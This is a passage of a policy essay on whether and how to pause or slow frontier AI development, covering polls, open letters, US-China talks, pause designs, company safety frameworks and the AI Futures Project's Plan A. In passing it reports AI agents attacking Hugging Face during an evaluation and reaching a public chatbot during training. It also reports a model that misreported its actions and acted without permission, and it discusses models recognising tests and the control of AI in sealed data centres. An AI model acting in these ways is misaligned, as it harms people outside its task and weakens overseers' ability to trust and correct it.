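|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 US adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", until regulation is stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 US adults | What AI companies in the US should do | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
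| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

(Quinnipiac's sample size comes from a Korean report, 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, and the last two answers come from an Arabic one, Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.)

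The apparent fall in support for a pause, from 67% in Verasight's poll to 30% in Quinnipiac's, is almost certainly due to the different questions they asked. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause and asked only whether they agreed. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, which most people who wanted a change preferred. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. So a large majority would like slower progress, but only about three in ten would choose a pause first.

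None of these polls repeats an earlier question about pausing, so they can't show whether support is growing. But Quinnipiac has asked more than once whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It had barely changed by September, at 53%, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI had halted some of its training in the meantime.

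That is slight evidence against expecting incidents to create political will, though a question about daily life may not capture worries about catastrophe. Opposition to new data centres nearby did rise over the same six months, from 65% to 72%. Opinion has also moved in AI's favour before, with Americans' attitudes improving for two years until they cooled in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

We can learn little from the polls about what people would give up for a pause. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards mentioned slower AI development, but many respondents probably wouldn't consider that a sacrifice. Pollsters also didn't ask whether people would support a second pause if the first had revealed nothing alarming, which is what we would most like to know about r.

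Polling suggests that public opinion isn't the main obstacle to a pause in the United States. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### Preparing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

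The letter says the world may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026), but it doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. This is the policy of creating the means to pause before calling for one, and the signatories include people who run the companies that a pause would stop. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and wanted to go somewhat further.

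Others soon asked for more. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, went further in November, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and saying this couldn't wait until 2027.

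The US and Chinese governments have moved more slowly. In September they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two months later they still hadn't settled the channel's details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

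Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi also told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi didn't propose a slowdown, and he has urged countries to adopt open-source AI, which could make any later pause harder to police.

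Trump's own position that week was less encouraging for supporters of a pause. He told the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," his preferred abbreviation for AI (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). Afterwards he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes Bessent on the race with China: "We must stay ahead."

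By early December, four months after the employees' letter, neither government had proposed a pause. The two countries had a dialogue and an unfinished incident channel, but no way to verify a halt in training. Supporters of an early pause could reasonably argue that governments won't build a verification system until they need one, but a pause doesn't guarantee that they will build it then. The nuclear test moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors.

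Trump's remark about trillions of dollars also reflects the growing cost of stopping. Companies and investors have already organised politically, before any pause. In August 2025 a group that included OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI.

If rising financial stakes are making a later pause unlikely, there is less to lose by pausing early. If a later pause would be worth 2.7 times as much as an early one but has only a 30% chance of happening without an early pause, pausing early is better even if it rules out the later pause. People who expect growing public concern to outweigh the financial stakes have more reason to protect the chance of a later pause.

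### Does one restriction lead to another?

The US government's restrictions on AI models in mid-2026 provide a small test. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged that its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials used the first restriction as a standard for imposing the second, which is how supporters of an early pause expect precedent to work.

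It was a limited precedent because neither restriction stopped development, and a few months later Trump promised not to let anyone stifle the technology.

Other pauses have also been followed by more. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work more than once in 2026, and two halts to government funding followed the voluntary pause in bird flu research. These cases show that one pause needn't rule out another. But new accidents or new worries prompted many of the later pauses, so these cases can't show whether the earlier pauses made the later ones more likely.

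### The COVID-19 comparison

People who doubt that practice helps often mention COVID-19. They suspect that before 2020 most people would have agreed that a dangerous pandemic could justify strict measures. Many came to oppose the measures after living through them, so governments may find it harder to impose them again.

The evidence on whether people keep complying with a measure varies with how demanding the measure is. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours and hypothesized pandemic fatigue* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used surveys of about 239,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, and found that people kept their distance from others less as the months passed but wore masks more. Keeping away from friends is hard and gets harder, while wearing a mask is fairly easy and can become a habit.

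*Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) studied lockdowns in 152 countries. Strict lockdowns reduced deaths, but the effect was significantly weaker after about four months, partly because people were moving around more. This is evidence that a burdensome restriction becomes less effective if it goes on too long. We can infer less from it about whether a government can impose one again after a break, and in England most people still supported a third national lockdown in January 2021.

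Changes in the law are a better guide to the long term than compliance. In September 2021, Kaiser Health News reported that at least 26 American states had passed laws permanently weakening the government's public health powers. Legislators were responding to officials' use of those powers during the pandemic. This is the best evidence from the pandemic that an early pause could backfire.

South Korea's experience suggests the opposite. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first commercial COVID-19 test in February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case, and tested people on a large scale while the United States was still struggling to start. The first emergency clearly left South Korea better prepared for the next. But it was better prepared because it had fixed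 the failures of 2015, and it hadn't needed a lockdown to learn from them.

A pause in frontier training would disrupt ordinary life much less than a lockdown did. Most people could keep using the AI they already had, so there is little reason to expect the public to tire of a six-month pause, unless it caused a sharp fall in share prices. But the benefits would be harder to see. During the pandemic, people could watch cases and deaths fall, while a successful AI pause might only prevent something that nobody was sure would happen.

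The opposition would also be different, because a few companies and investors would lose a great deal and would have the money and motive to lobby against the new powers after the public had stopped paying attention. An early pause is therefore more likely to end up like the American public health laws than like physical distancing.

Even so, waiting would be better only if the backlash were large. Suppose pausing early cut the chance of a later pause from 50% to 30%. Pausing early would still be better if the later pause were worth 2.7 times as much as the early one. If the later pause were worth ten times as much, waiting would be better, because the backlash would reduce the later pause's expected value by twice what the early pause was worth.

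## Could several pauses or a steady slowdown do better than one pause?

An early pause and a late one are only two ways to use a limited amount of delay. Six months could also come as several short stops, as stops that begin only when tests find a particular danger, or as a year of development at half speed. (At half speed, six months' worth of progress takes twelve, so everything after it arrives six months late.)

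| Design | Research it allows | How development restarts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long pause | Long projects, but only on models that exist when it starts | All at once | It comes at the wrong time, or companies resume with a sudden jump |
| Several short pauses | Short projects, on newer models each time | Several times, with a decision each time | Setup uses up the time, or the later pauses never happen |
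| Pauses set off by a trigger | Mostly work on the danger that set off the pause | When the developer shows that it has dealt with the danger | Tests miss the danger, or the developer changes the rule |
| Steady slowdown | Continuous work on each new model | Companies speed up again | Companies go faster than agreed and nobody notices |

### Six months, divided up

Suppose setup takes two months, as in the earlier examples. A single six-month pause leaves four months for research. Three two-month pauses leave none if everyone has to set up again each time. If setup carries over, only the first pause is spent on it, and the other two again give four months of research. If restarting takes one month in each later pause, two months are left for research.

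In this example, splitting the pause therefore adds no research time and may remove all of it. Whether setup carries over from one pause to the next depends on what people do in between. Researchers who go back to building products will lose touch with the safety work, and their tests will go out of date.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 suggest that some setup carries over from one pause to the next. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says that its September security tests provided "evidence about the protections we already had in place". It probably couldn't have done so much in 11 days if it had started from nothing.

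The main advantage of several pauses is that nobody has to pick the right date. In the earlier example about when to start, a month of research was worth 1 now, 1.64 in a year and 2.7 in two years, and dangerous AI was equally likely to arrive just after one, two or three years. With two months of setup, a six-month pause has an expected value of 4.0 if it starts now, 6.6 in a year and 7.2 in two years. Three two-month pauses on those dates have an expected value of 6.9 if setup carries over from one pause to the next, which is nearly as good as a single pause on the best date. The second pause would also have produced useful research even if dangerous AI arrived before the third.

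But a series of pauses is easier to abandon partway. If each pause has an 80% chance of happening provided the one before it did, the second has a 64% chance and the third has a 51% chance. All the research happens in those two pauses, so the expected total is 2.3 productive months, compared with 3.2 for a single pause with an 80% chance of happening.

A slowdown can lose less research time to setup than a full pause. Suppose a company's speed depends only on how many of its 100 capability researchers are working. In a six-month pause, all 100 move to safety work, lose two months each to setup and complete 400 researcher-months of safety work. In a year at half speed, only 50 move, but they complete 500 because the company has half as many people to set up. The real difference would probably be smaller, since AI agents now do part of the work and the company could keep its fastest people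 on capabilities.

### Learning from each new model

People who prefer a slowdown to a pause of the same total length argue that alignment problems appear gradually, as models improve. During a slowdown, researchers can try a fix on one model, see whether it still works on the next, and change it if it doesn't. During a full pause, they can study existing models in depth but can't find out which of their fixes will work on later ones.

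The effect of splitting up a pause depends on how long the safety problems take to solve. Suppose a company normally releases four models a year, so an established safety team has three months with each. Six extra months, spread evenly, would give the team 4.5 months with each model. Three two-month pauses would give it five months with three of the models and three months with the fourth. A single six-month pause would give it nine months with one model and three months with each of the others.

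| Time needed to find and fix a model's main faults | Models fixed in time with a slowdown | With three two-month pauses | With one six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 months | None | 3 | 1 |
| 8 months | None | None | 1 |

So a slowdown is best when fairly small problems keep arising, while a big problem is better handled with a long pause. The table is too strict, because researchers can keep working on a model after its successor arrives. But by then the successor may have the same fault and more power to do harm.

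Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects some big problems on the way to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to halt and reassess several times, and might have to restart some training runs with a different design. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment. On this view, even a steady slowdown would need to include pauses, because developers who found a serious fault would still have to stop.

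### How fast is half speed?

A stop is easier to define than a slowdown. If a company has promised not to train any new frontier model, one large training run violates that promise. Defining a slowdown requires a measure of progress, an estimate of how fast the company would otherwise have gone, and agreement on how much slower it should go.

OpenAI has suggested a measure. Its proposal of 30 November 2026 would set capability thresholds using perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

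perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem seems worse, because a company could keep its models' perplexity steady and still make them far more capable. OpenAI published its models' scores to encourage a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also doesn't settle who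 would enforce the thresholds.

Limits on computing power would be easier to check. One of the AI Futures Project's near-term ideas is to require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. This would slow research, but nobody could say exactly how much, because better methods get more out of the same chips.

Small violations would be hard to detect under any measure. A company that agreed to run at 50% of its normal speed but ran at 60% would make an extra 1.2 months of progress in a year, and it could easily attribute the difference to a few good ideas.

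The companies' current claims to be slowing down have the same problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company's safety requirements now slow its releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The newer model might have arrived even sooner without the requirements, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

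A slowdown does have one practical advantage over a stop, because governments can adjust its pace. Kokotajlo points out that if governments suspected a secret project, they could let the inspected companies go just fast enough to stay ahead of it. During a complete stop, the secret project would gradually catch up.

### Stopping when a test says so

Conditional pauses avoid the problem of measuring speed, because development continues normally until a model reaches a stated level of danger. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, who preferred this to an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. The developer would have to stop once the model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, and could continue only after providing enough evidence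 that the associated risks would not arise.

The participant thought people would gain experience with stronger models before the stop, which might help them deal with misuse. But a trigger gives companies more to manipulate than a flat ban does.

Another participant replied that governments couldn't wait for an alarming test result before negotiating. He had proposed a pause starting in two years, but he also expected models to set off the remaining alarms sooner than that. If they did, a conditional pause would begin before his.

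They also disagreed about when to judge a model's safety. The supporter of conditional pauses wanted developers to train a model first and evaluate it afterwards, which was reasonable for the models of 2023 but is much less so now. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the agent that reached a public chatbot in September did so during a training run. If a model can do harm before testing is finished, some of the conditions have to apply before training continues.

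### What the companies promised

OpenAI already had a rule of this kind. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

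This is the best example so far of a conditional commitment affecting development, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on a possibility instead of waiting for proof. But the Hugging Face attack had already forced it to stop much of the same work, so we can't tell what the rule would have achieved alone. OpenAI's leaders can also reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees them. The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

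The condition for restarting was vaguer. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment", and only OpenAI could decide when it had enough.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, before the pledge had faced a severe test. It still paused parts of its training twice within six months, and in the autumn it delayed pretraining, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but rivals and governments can't plan around pauses that depend entirely on what its executives think at the time.

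### Permission to continue

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter approach on 28 September 2026, while training of the company's most capable models was stopped. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

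When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, an ordinary trigger lets the developer carry on, because no test has found a problem. A safety case requirement would make the developer wait until it can explain why the run is safe. This could slow development considerably, since each run would need its own argument and some arguments would fail.

How a pause works matters more than what it is called. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track whether models recognise tests and set a level of recognition that would block further training. They would also record the models' actions in logs the models couldn't alter. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent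 alert in time. Managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which might do more than the veto to make them take it seriously.

However, everyone with a veto would work for the company. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, and OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. By mid-November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" by its internal safety advisers, but that wording doesn't specify how often they are.

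OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold back a model. According to the company's explanation, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results were specific enough that they could justify the decision, but OpenAI had to give up a release and could still train other models.

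Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond with its own conditional hold. Anthropic would release no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of 2026, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or Sol first or someone else caught up. The condition was easy to check because releases are public, but one competitor's release could end the hold. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so the hold would have ended after seven weeks.

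To last longer, such conditions would need to apply to every leading company, and someone outside those companies would need to judge whether they had been met. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If its staff could veto a training run, the safety case would be a much stronger check, but nothing so far suggests that the companies will give them that power.

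### A slowdown with two stops in it

The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines most of these designs. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of in one year (Axios' *First look* (2026)). The stages below come from *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten.

| Stage | What companies may do | What allows the next stage |
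|---|---|---|
| First stop, around 2029 | Run existing models but train no new ones | The United States and China can inspect each other's data centres and have agreed on rules |
| Controlled rise, early 2030s | Train models up to a shared capability limit and publish their methods | Both countries raise the limit together, step by step, until AI matches the best human experts |
| Second stop, mid-2030s | Use AI at that level, including for alignment research | Great confidence that the AI systems are fully aligned |
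| Handover, around 2040 | Let AI systems prevent disasters such as a nuclear launch, and then build superintelligence | |

The second stop comes when AI reaches the level of top human experts, because the authors think people could still control such systems. Guards and other AI systems would watch them inside sealed data centres, so researchers could get useful work from them without fully trusting them. These methods would not contain a superintelligence.

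This is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. The authors expect the economy to grow so fast in the 2030s that it might double in a year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Anyone who wants a pause to give society time to adjust might find this pace much too fast.

The AI Futures Project considered stopping completely, which it calls Plan S. It fears that a treaty would collapse before anyone had solved alignment, and that a country could meanwhile use hidden chips to build dangerous AI. But its preferred version of Plan S, stopping for several years, making a plan and then resuming, is close to the start of Plan A. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety early on. The choice between a long stop and a staged slowdown therefore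 depends on the same two uncertainties as the choice of when to pause.

Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He hopes that publishing all research will help, because rival companies would have a reason to look for flaws in each other's safety cases. He thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even if governments carried out the plan. One mistaken approval is enough for a restart to go wrong, and Plan A involves many approvals because each rise in the capability limit is a small restart.

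### Who would agree to it?

The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices and that every other country behaves as it normally would. The authors chose this assumption to describe what a wise government could achieve. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the assumption so fantastic that smaller problems with the plan hardly mattered, and asked which president could possibly put the deal together. The authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly, but because they assume that America chooses well, they don't explain how a government would overcome that opposition or keep public support for ten years.

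A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed to a less obvious assumption, that by 2028 American politicians will believe there is a race to superintelligence and see it as part of their rivalry with China. The reader thought politicians who believed this might take over the AI companies instead, which would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated treaty.

China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such intrusive inspections because its models were perhaps eight months behind. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind usually does. That is a fair answer, but it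 implies that timing is harder, because both countries have to want the deal in the same year.

A more damaging objection in the same critique is that the two governments would have no court, vote or agreed test for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban this because their safety cases depend on testing a model before people use it, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, at a time when each country could destroy the other's newest data centres.

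Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thought even this loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. He may be right, but the weakness affects every restart in the plan. If the countries have no way to decide whether a safety case is good enough, the more cautious country can block progress indefinitely, and the less cautious one can go ahead and dare the other to respond.

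Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A as written, but thinks people who call it politically impossible should work on an alternative. In his *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he notes that the US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model would have sounded just as fantastical a few months earlier.

He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects Plan A to fail for technical reasons, because people working on alignment with AI are likely to settle on wrong answers. But Soares doesn't think trying it would necessarily be fatal. Research during the slowdown might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut development down completely, if they were willing to heed it.
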